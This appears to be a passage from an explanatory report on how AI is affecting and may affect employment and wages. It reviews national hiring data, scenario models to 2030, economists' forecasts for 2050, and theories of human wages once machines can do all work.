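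Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained people to use them, 93 per cent of workers had tried them and 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the time saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. We would expect this pattern if firms first use AI to rearrange jobs, and it shows how a large gain in ability can leave employment unchanged.

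The Danish result counts against the simplest account, in which a firm installs a chatbot and stops hiring juniors, but it does not rule out other effects of AI. Managers might freeze hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not their staff use it yet, and a comparison of users with non-users would not detect this. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such freezes as a possible cause, along with the state of the economy. Their records also end in December 2024, when firms mainly had chatbots rather than agents that could complete whole projects, and the American gap has widened since then.

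### France, Canada and the wider labour market

The French evidence resembles the American evidence. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022 (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*). It found no discernible fall in total headcount. Both can be true because a firm that makes fewer permanent hires can keep its headcount steady if fewer people leave or if it uses temporary contracts.

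Statistics Canada was more sceptical, as CityNews Toronto reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Something other than AI must explain the fall in those jobs, and it may well have reduced hiring in exposed jobs too. AI could still have added to the decline, but a modest effect would be hard to detect during a general slump.

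The evidence on American graduates is also mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. To check whether discouraged graduates were hiding a rise, they also counted people who wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed. This made the rate nearly two points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The two results need not conflict, because most of Fairlie and Wu's comparisons cover graduates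 in every subject, and graduates who take jobs outside their field do not count as unemployed.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has looked for disruption across the whole American workforce. Its researchers use a dissimilarity index to track changes in the occupational mix, which is the share of workers in each occupation. The index is the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If 5 in every 100 workers stopped being clerks and became nurses, the index would be 5 per cent. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the index should rise unusually fast.

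In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of US jobs changed at a pace similar to that in the early years of the personal computer and the internet, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the Yale Budget Lab researchers called this "not a large difference" and said it began before AI was widely used, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

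A stable mix of occupations is good evidence against mass displacement, but the fall in young workers' employment in the payroll data is too small to shift the mix much. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations. Even if every missing young worker had gone into an unexposed job, the index would move by little more than one percentage point, so both American findings can be right.

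A count of missing jobs can make the effect look much larger. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But the estimate does not separate the effects of different causes. The gap reflects everything that has happened since 2019, including higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and the report's researchers acknowledge that both may have contributed.

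### What employment data can reveal

No one can observe what employers would have done without AI, so these studies rely on imperfect comparisons. Less exposed occupations differ from exposed ones in education and pay, firms that avoid AI still compete with firms that use it, and earlier decades had their own booms and slumps. The evidence suggests that there has been no general loss of jobs, but that some office occupations have become harder to enter. AI may have contributed to this, but that is unproven.

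The payroll evidence may also be out of date, since the data stop in June 2026, five months before Claude Fable 5.2 appeared. ADP's records cover employees, whereas the Remote Labor Index tests freelance work. If clients stopped hiring illustrators by the project and gave the briefs to an AI agent, the loss would not appear in the payroll data.

None of these figures measures human disempowerment well, because people can keep their jobs while AI makes the decisions. An AI company could leave most of its research to its own models and still be hiring. The Danish survey comes closest to measuring who decides, since some workers reported new tasks overseeing AI. Those workers may still control the work, or they may only check a sample of the AI's decisions. A researcher would need to know how often the overseers reject the AI's work, and whether anyone can overrule the overseers, to tell which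 is true.

The decline in junior hiring may indirectly affect human control of AI. EconoTimes reports that Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where senior staff will come from if junior posts disappear. An organisation that trains no beginners may eventually have nobody who understands the work well enough to notice the AI's mistakes. Employment data could show the fall in beginners years before anyone could observe this loss of expertise.

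## How much displacement do economists expect by 2030 and 2050?

Economists' scenarios for 2030 range from job losses too small to notice in national statistics to an American unemployment rate of about 12 per cent, higher than in any year of the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic. The typical economist in a survey published in March 2026 expected about 58 per cent of American adults to have a job or be looking for one in 2050, down from 62 per cent. The typical forecast was 55 per cent if AI advances rapidly.

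### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They choose values for a handful of inputs and use their version of the task model to calculate output, wages and unemployment. They do not predict how capable AI will become or assign a probability to any of the three scenarios.

In the model, AI affects only the work of people in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who are about 62 per cent of workers. The rest include builders, drivers and cleaners.

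| Assumption for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work that people actually use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker instead of assisting | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
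| Effectiveness of a job search outside the worker's own group, compared with inside it | 17% | 8% | 4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all tasks done with AI: 4, 12 or 30 per cent. The researchers' estimates for mid-2026 imply a share of 1.4 per cent. AI use would therefore have to almost triple in three and a half years to match the modest scenario, and grow about twentyfold to match the extreme one.

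Some of the modest values resemble past experience. New tasks offset about half of the automated ones in the United States between 1987 and 2017, according to earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo. The 17 per cent for job searches comes from a government survey in which about one in seven unemployed people who found work moved between the two groups. The substantial and extreme values are mostly assumptions, because AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure how they fare.

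The researchers estimate the effect on productivity by adding up the savings on individual tasks. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 per cent of the tasks, labour accounts for 60 per cent of costs, and the 57 per cent gain on each task is 0.45 in the natural logarithms the model uses. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.6 by 0.45 gives a productivity rise of about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more, because automation makes capital more profitable and investors then supply more of it.

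| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with the path without AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with the path without AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
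| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group gain almost nothing. If GDP without AI is 100, workers receive 60. With AI, GDP is 132.4 and workers receive 45.2 per cent of it, which is also about 60. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 per cent higher. Among workers, builders and cleaners gain roughly what office workers lose, because demand for their work is higher in a richer economy and AI does none of it. Making up the cognitive workers' losses would take a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP.

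The unemployment figures depend heavily on how fast wages fall. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages move half of the way each year towards the level at which every displaced worker could find cognitive work. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would be only 2.6 per cent, but their pay would be 42 per cent lower than without AI. If wages hardly moved, 24 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Unemployment could therefore be low in 2030 even if AI had greatly reduced office workers' pay.

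Average wages depend on how easily the economy can add capital such as computers and data centres. In the extreme scenario, they end 9.7 per cent higher than they would without AI. The gain would be 30 per cent if investors supplied unlimited capital at the usual return, but wages would end 9 per cent lower than without AI if capital were much scarcer than the researchers assume.

### What the scenarios leave out

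None of the three scenarios includes advanced robots, which is one reason manual workers do so well in them and the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. They also leave out catastrophic risks and political economy, such as governments restricting AI or voters demanding a share of the gains. The model therefore contains no information about human disempowerment, even in the scenario where AI does almost a third of the work.

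Other omissions probably make the model understate the harm to workers. Laid-off workers in the model do not cause further layoffs by spending less. Workers who change occupation earn the going wage in the new one immediately, whereas studies find that displaced workers typically lose 10 to 20 per cent of their pay when they find another job. The researchers also think they may have underestimated how much AI could speed up research. In their model, ideas discovered with AI's help raise productivity slightly but never improve AI itself.

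Anthropic sells AI and benefits if people believe it is powerful. It asked outside economists, including Acemoglu and Autor, to comment on a draft, but did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Anthropic's guide for the public, *What will our economic future look like?*, lists unresolved objections. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible. The guide adds that the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI, which develops its own better successors.

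The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent above its path without AI and unemployment at 4.6 per cent. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic. About 30 per cent expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

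The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so current employment figures cannot show which one is under way. The small effects found so far are consistent with the early years of all three.

### Acemoglu's lower estimate

Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He used Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. MIT's business school, Sloan, reports that he expected AI to do only about 5 per cent of tasks profitably within the decade. A gain of 0.66 per cent would then imply an average cost saving of about 13 per cent on those tasks.

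Acemoglu thought that even 0.66 per cent might be too high. The early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, such as those with a clear right answer. In harder tasks the best decision depends on context, and there may be no objective measure of success from which an AI system could learn. Allowing for this lowered his ceiling to 0.53 per cent. With extra investment included, he put the rise in GDP at 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

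The modest scenario produces a similar rise in GDP, but by 2030. Korinek and colleagues use much the same arithmetic as Acemoglu, so most of the gap between his estimate and the extreme scenario comes from their different inputs. People in the extreme scenario use AI for seven and a half times as many tasks as in the modest one, and the gain on each task is about 2.7 times as large in logarithms, which together raise the productivity effect about twentyfold. Acemoglu took his numbers from studies available in 2024, so his method could still be sound even if his inputs are out of date.

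AI could have a large effect on workers even if it raises productivity only slightly, as with the "so-so automation" described earlier. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks and runs on scarce capital. GDP is 7.2 per cent higher in 2030, while workers' total income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of GDP. Acemoglu has also asked, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?"

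### A survey of economists and forecasters

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people what they expected to happen by 2030 and 2050. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts were paid by the hour.

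Only about 3 per cent of the nearly 4,900 experts invited completed the survey, so they may not be typical. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers adjusted for this by giving more weight to under-represented economists, which made the forecasts for labour force participation more extreme.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone was using it for that purpose. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human professional:

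| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few original solutions | Rapid improvements to existing technology | Years of work done in months or days |
| Robots | Can load a dishwasher in some modern homes | Can do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Can work in any home in the world, faster than most people |
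| Average probability given by economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Every group thought the rapid scenario the least likely. But economists' forecasts for the economy were cautious even when they assumed that it would happen. These are their median answers:

| | 2025 | 2030, overall forecast | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
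| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Annual GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

The labour share starts lower here than in the Anthropic model because the survey used a different measure, which covers only businesses outside farming.

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation in the rapid scenario to AI. In that scenario, economists expect participation to fall seven points, from 62 per cent in February 2026 to 55 per cent by 2050. If AI progress is slow, they expect it to fall 2.8 points to 59.2 per cent, mostly because the population is ageing. The remaining 4.2 points are the estimated effect of AI. This is 60 per cent of the decline, or about 11 million of today's American adults, which the researchers round down to half and 10 million. The calculation is approximate, because the slow scenario also includes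 some AI progress and a world of rapid progress might differ in other ways.

The economists surveyed expected unemployment of 5 per cent in both 2030 and 2050, or 6 per cent if progress is rapid. This is far below the 10 to 20 per cent that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 might come within five years. The survey's AI specialists were more pessimistic about 2050, expecting 8 per cent unemployment and a labour share of 40 per cent if progress is rapid.

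The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the economists' 80 per cent range for labour force participation in 2050 after rapid AI progress as 45.5 to 61 per cent. Pooling all the economists' answers gives about a one-in-seven chance of a rate below 45 per cent, which would be lower than any in modern US history.

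### How the survey compares with the model

The survey's rapid scenario involves more capable AI than the extreme scenario in the Anthropic model, since it includes robots that surpass people at most physical work. Yet the economists expected it to raise GDP much less. They expected growth of 3.3 per cent a year after rapid progress and 2 per cent after slow progress, a difference that would make GDP only 6 or 7 per cent larger after five years. That is close to the gain in the Anthropic model's substantial scenario and far below the 32 per cent in its extreme one.

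The forecasts for jobs are closer together than the unemployment rates suggest. Korinek and colleagues assume that everybody who loses a job keeps looking for another, while the surveyed economists expected some people to give up. People who stop looking aren't counted as unemployed, so the share of all adults who have jobs is a better comparison. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI lowers that share by about five percentage points if labour force participation stays at 62 per cent. In the survey, the share in 2030 is a little under three points lower after rapid AI progress than after slow progress.

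Economists gave several reasons for expecting such capable machines to have so little effect. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, because firms had to reorganise around them. Power stations and data centres take years to build, and trade wars and an ageing population could cancel out some of the gains. Even if AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected workers to use generative AI in only 24 per cent of their working hours in 2030. That figure excludes work that AI does alone, so it understates how much work AI would do.

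### Why forecasters disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance, or spread, of the forecasts.

They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid AI progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 8 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent if it does not, so her overall forecast is 4.4 per cent. The other gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects growth of 6 per cent with it and 2.4 per cent without it, so his overall forecast is about 2.8 per cent. If he accepted her 40 per cent chance and changed nothing else, his forecast would rise to 3.8 per cent. That would close two thirds of the gap, so they disagree mainly about how likely rapid AI progress is.

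In reality, the middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a 7 to 20 per cent chance. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would lower a typical forecast for participation in 2050 by only about half a percentage point, because the median forecasts for slow and rapid progress are 4.2 points apart. But even among economists who assumed the same level of progress, participation forecasts had a standard deviation of about four points.

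| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | GDP growth to 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy, given the level of AI progress | 79% | 57% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy, given the level of AI progress | 16% | 40% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 5% | 4% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

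Most of the spread comes from uncertainty, which is different from disagreement because two people can be equally unsure. Only the second and fourth rows test Cunningham's claim, and disagreement about the economy is far larger in both columns.

The method probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers asked for ranges only for the rapid scenario and for the future overall, so they had to treat slow and moderate progress as a single case. Economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress was, with the middle half of estimates ranging from 17 to 60 per cent. Any effect this had on their forecasts appears in the table as disagreement about the economy. Economists could also picture different machines when they read the same description. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster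 progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

"The economy" is also a broad category here, covering how quickly firms adopt AI, whether they use it to replace workers and whether new tasks appear. These are most of the inputs in the Anthropic model. Economists who agree on what AI will be able to do can therefore still expect very different numbers of lost jobs.

### Have the 2030 scenarios already dated?

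By late 2026, AI had gone beyond parts of the slow scenario, which was meant to describe the end of 2030. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. In the slow scenario, AI completes about half of programming jobs that take eight hours. The two measures cover different kinds of work, but they suggest that AI reached a similar level of ability four years early. AI systems have also proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, whereas in the slow scenario people still make almost all breakthroughs.

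AI is still some way from the moderate scenario. A system that fails more than half of its freelance projects falls short of completing almost all jobs of up to five days, and it does not meet the survey's standard of being as reliable as a professional. The rapid scenario, in which no freelance programmer can outperform AI, is even further away. Freelance project results also don't measure what robots can do, and limits in robotics could keep AI from matching a scenario overall even if software advances quickly.

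If slow progress is now very unlikely, the 39 per cent probability that economists gave it must be divided between the other two scenarios. Doing so in proportion to their original probabilities would raise the rapid scenario from 14 to about 23 per cent. Economists on a separate panel, surveyed in February and early March 2026, gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 per cent, compared with a median of 10 per cent in the main survey. Opinion may have been shifting, but the panels had different members. In June 2025, a large group of experts had already put the probability at about 22 per cent, though they were asked a slightly different question.

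The second panel had higher expectations of AI but did not expect a very different economy. Its median forecast for annual growth to 2030, assuming rapid AI progress, was 3.0 per cent, slightly below the main survey's 3.3 per cent. This fits the finding that forecasts depend more on beliefs about the economy than on beliefs about AI. News of more capable systems may therefore not change economists' minds much until those systems affect output or jobs.

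Workers' share of American income fell to a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. If the survey used the same measure, the share is already below the 54.3 per cent that the median economist expected in 2030, and only a point above the forecast for rapid progress. AI may not be the cause, since the share was falling long before ChatGPT and can change from quarter to quarter for other reasons.

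## What would human work be worth if machines could do all of it?

The typical economist in the 2026 survey expects more than half of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, even after rapid AI progress. Other economists have modelled what would happen to pay if machines could do every job. In most of their models, people would still earn wages, but nearly all income would go to the owners of the machines. It is much less certain that those wages would be enough to live on.

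### Pay and the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. The compute may cost more than anyone would pay, so AGI in this sense could exist while people still did most jobs. The definition covers physical work, which computers do by controlling machines, and work that seems to need a human being. An AI therapist might need a vast amount of compute to make up for not being human, but Restrepo assumes some amount would be enough. He also assumes the world's supply of compute will keep growing without limit.

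Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. If the amount of such work stayed fixed while everything else grew, its price would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is work that people value but that does not hold back growth, such as crafts, hospitality, design and customer support. He suspects that academic economics is supplementary too.

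Under these assumptions, machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI runs the power stations but people still do all the grid repairs. As more stations open, each hour of repair becomes more valuable and the repairers' pay rises. Suppose also that the compute needed to replace an hour of their work could earn £200 elsewhere. Once repairers charge more than £200 an hour, the grid company saves money by using AI instead. Repairers can keep working alongside the AI, but they cannot charge more than £200 an hour.

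Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it pays too little to make automation worthwhile. If potters earn £30 an hour and replacing one would take £200 worth of compute an hour, nobody will automate pottery.

In Restrepo's equations, the wage of someone who competes with AI settles at A × CEU, where A is the output that one more unit of compute produces and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to replicate whichever of the worker's possible tasks is hardest for a computer. If replacing an hour of work takes 50 units and each unit produces £4 of output, the wage is £200 an hour. People whose best skill is used in supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than this formula would give for their skill.

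Before AGI, more computers make each worker more valuable, but afterwards the contributions of people and computers simply add up. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute, and each unit produces £1 billion a year. With another 100 units of actual compute, output is £200 billion and workers receive half. With 9,900 units, output is £10 trillion and workers still receive £100 billion, which is now 1 per cent of the total. If half the workers stopped working, output would fall by only 0.5 per cent, which is what Restrepo means by his title.

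The labour share therefore tends to zero without any fall in wages. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy would not employ them for less. Individual workers could still earn less, since the argument only covers the total. The argument also fails if production needs scarce resources besides labour, such as land and energy, because the people in the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them.

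Wages could also rise in the long run. In an extension of the model, AI does scientific research, technology keeps improving, and each unit of compute produces more. An hour of human work is worth a fixed amount of compute, so its value rises as well. But output grows faster than wages because the amount of compute is also growing, so the labour share still tends to zero.

Pay adjusts smoothly if firms know how to automate a task but must wait for enough compute, but it can drop suddenly if compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software. A sudden drop is certain when AI masters the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, because their scarcity had kept their pay up and they have no other such task to move to.

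### When would machines outweigh people?

Once AI does all bottleneck work, Restrepo's model also caps workers' share of income at their share of total compute, counting each person as the compute needed to replace them. Based on estimates for the human brain, he estimates that replacing one person would take between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second.

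At the lower figure, 8 billion people perform the equivalent of 8 × 10^24 operations a second, so the world's compute would have to grow about 8,000-fold to match them, or 8 million-fold at the higher figure.

| Growth in world compute from 10^21 | Upper limit on labour share, 10^15 per person | Upper limit on labour share, 10^18 per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| 8,000-fold | 50% | 99.9% |
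| 1 million-fold | 0.8% | 89% |
| 8 million-fold | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 billion-fold | Almost zero | 0.8% |

If AGI needed as much compute as a brain, the world's current computers could replace between 1,000 and a million people. By Restrepo's figures, the world's compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and another thousandfold by 2025. At the more recent pace, it would match 8 billion people in about 23 years if it can replace a million people now, or 41 years if it can replace only 1,000. He cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54, which would make human brains a negligible part of the total.

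These dates are very rough, because the compute in a brain is a poor guide to the compute needed for a job. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with far less compute than a brain, and other tasks may need far more. Better software would also change the figures. If it halved the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so wages would stay the same. But existing computers could do the work of twice as many people, so the labour share would fall sooner.

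### Doubts about the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, praise his approach but are much less confident that workers would gain. His guarantee is relative to an economy with no automation, whereas people today already use computers. Workers who left for a zone without AGI would want to take their computers with them. If demand for AI had made computers more expensive, those workers could end up poorer than they are now. Thompson and colleagues also point out that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

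Restrepo assumes that doubling compute and labour doubles output, but a shortage of materials such as rare earth minerals could prevent that, however capable the machines were. He argues that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That total could rise without wages rising, however, so a worker who owned no land might not benefit.

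Compute may not be able to replace every worker. Spectators watch athletes partly because they are human beings who struggle, and a faster robot would not offer the same thing. Thompson and colleagues accept that this may not matter much for growth, because the economy can grow without people if machines do enough kinds of work, even if sport remains human.

Restrepo also assumes that competition makes employers pay workers what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could become powerful enough to change that, which is a political risk of automation.

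Their last objection is that compute may grow too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–18. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If chips stopped getting better, an 8,000-fold increase in compute would cost about 8,000 times as much.

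To show how much compute some abilities might need, Thompson and colleagues cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether AI can work out and apply unfamiliar rules. The best system scored 16 per cent, against a human average of 62 per cent, even though the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold. The example is now out of date, because by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent. That figure comes from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

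Cost may slow automation even after AI can do the work. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, such as visual inspection. It found that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Better algorithms could shorten that time. Thompson and colleagues also report that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models.

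### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic about wages. In an essay for the research group Epoch AI, he put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence, the minimum needed to stay alive, at roughly one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are guesses informed by an economic argument, not outputs of a model. He is still broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, state benefits or charity.

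His argument treats AGI as a huge increase in the supply of workers. He uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula for how output depends on its inputs:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land, which stands for anything scarce that investment cannot increase. A is the level of technology, not the price of compute as in Restrepo's equations. The exponents a, b and c add up to one, and each equals the share of income that goes to the input it is attached to.

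The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is aA L^(a−1) K^b W^c. Barnett gives no values for the exponents, but suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If AGI multiplies the labour supply by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage is multiplied by 100^−0.4, or 0.16, a fall of 84 per cent. It falls because far more workers share the same factories, so an extra worker adds less than before. Total output is still almost 16 times as large.

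Barnett thinks something like this could happen for a while, because companies can copy software much faster than anyone can build railways. But AGI would also help to build railways. If capital grows a hundredfold too, the wage still falls by 37 per cent (it is multiplied by 100^−0.1, or 0.63), entirely because of the shortage of land.

Better technology can keep wages from falling. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, technology must raise productivity by 58 per cent to hold wages steady. Over ten years, that is 4.7 per cent a year, which is very fast by past standards but perhaps not for an economy full of artificial scientists. Barnett therefore considers it plausible that wages will hold steady or rise for many years after AGI arrives.

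He does not expect this to last, because innovation must run into physical limits. Growth of only 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, more AI would again lower wages.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence because workers starved, and the resulting shortage of labour pushed wages back up. AGI would stop this recovery. If an AI worker costs less to run than a person costs to feed, companies can keep adding AI workers even after human wages have fallen below the price of food. They might also bid up farmland to build data centres, which would make food more expensive.

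Barnett and Restrepo reach different conclusions mainly because they treat different things as scarce. In Restrepo's main model, only compute and human skill are scarce, so people still earn the value of the compute their work saves. Barnett adds a resource in fixed supply, and its owners gain while workers lose. He also assumes that AGI is a perfect substitute for a human worker, so AI labour competes with people equally in every job. If people remain unusually good value in some tasks, wages need not fall as far.

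### Comparative advantage and the fate of the horse

The best-known argument for optimism comes from Smith (2024). *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. In an example from Smith's blog, Noahpinion, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the compute for a medical appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value as a doctor.

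This works as long as compute is scarce. As companies build more data centres, they run out of engineering work worth $2,000 an hour and the rent for compute falls, say to $100 an hour. If five of the human doctor's appointments do as much good as one of the AI's, she can charge no more than a fifth of the AI's price, or $20. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but her pay has fallen by up to 90 per cent. A patient who needs one good appointment rather than five poor ones might not hire her even at that price.

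Smith answers that compute will never be cheap in this sense. As AI makes society richer, society finds more valuable uses for it, so the cost of diverting it to a lesser use keeps rising "without limit". Restrepo's model only partly supports him. The price of compute never falls to zero in that model, but it keeps rising only if technology keeps improving. In the basic version, it settles at a fixed level.

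Restrepo also points out that Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise, though it is commonly misread that way. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country often makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative prices. In an AGI economy, the machines are like the large country, so people can gain from trading with them and still have their pay set by the price of compute.

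Other critics make the same point more generally. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the theory of comparative advantage does not predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

The blogger amistrongeryet, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that the theory of comparative advantage rests on simplifying assumptions that fail for strong AI. One is that each side has a fixed number of workers. A new human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, but a company with spare chips can copy an AI system in minutes.

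Horses also had a comparative advantage, but it did not keep them in work. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people's role in production would shrink as the role of horses did before tractors replaced them all. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the American horse population was 70 per cent below its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent below it by 1960. The paper concludes that no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment.

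Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, uses horses to criticise the usual measure of productivity, output divided by the number of workers. If a farm's harvest stays the same while tractors replace its horses, the harvest per horse rises until the last horse leaves. Average pay can be just as misleading. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, show that it can hold steady or rise in the surviving jobs while the total paid to workers shrinks, because there are fewer jobs. In a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that Smith discusses, highly paid specialists do well until machines take over the last human task, and then wages collapse, though not to zero.

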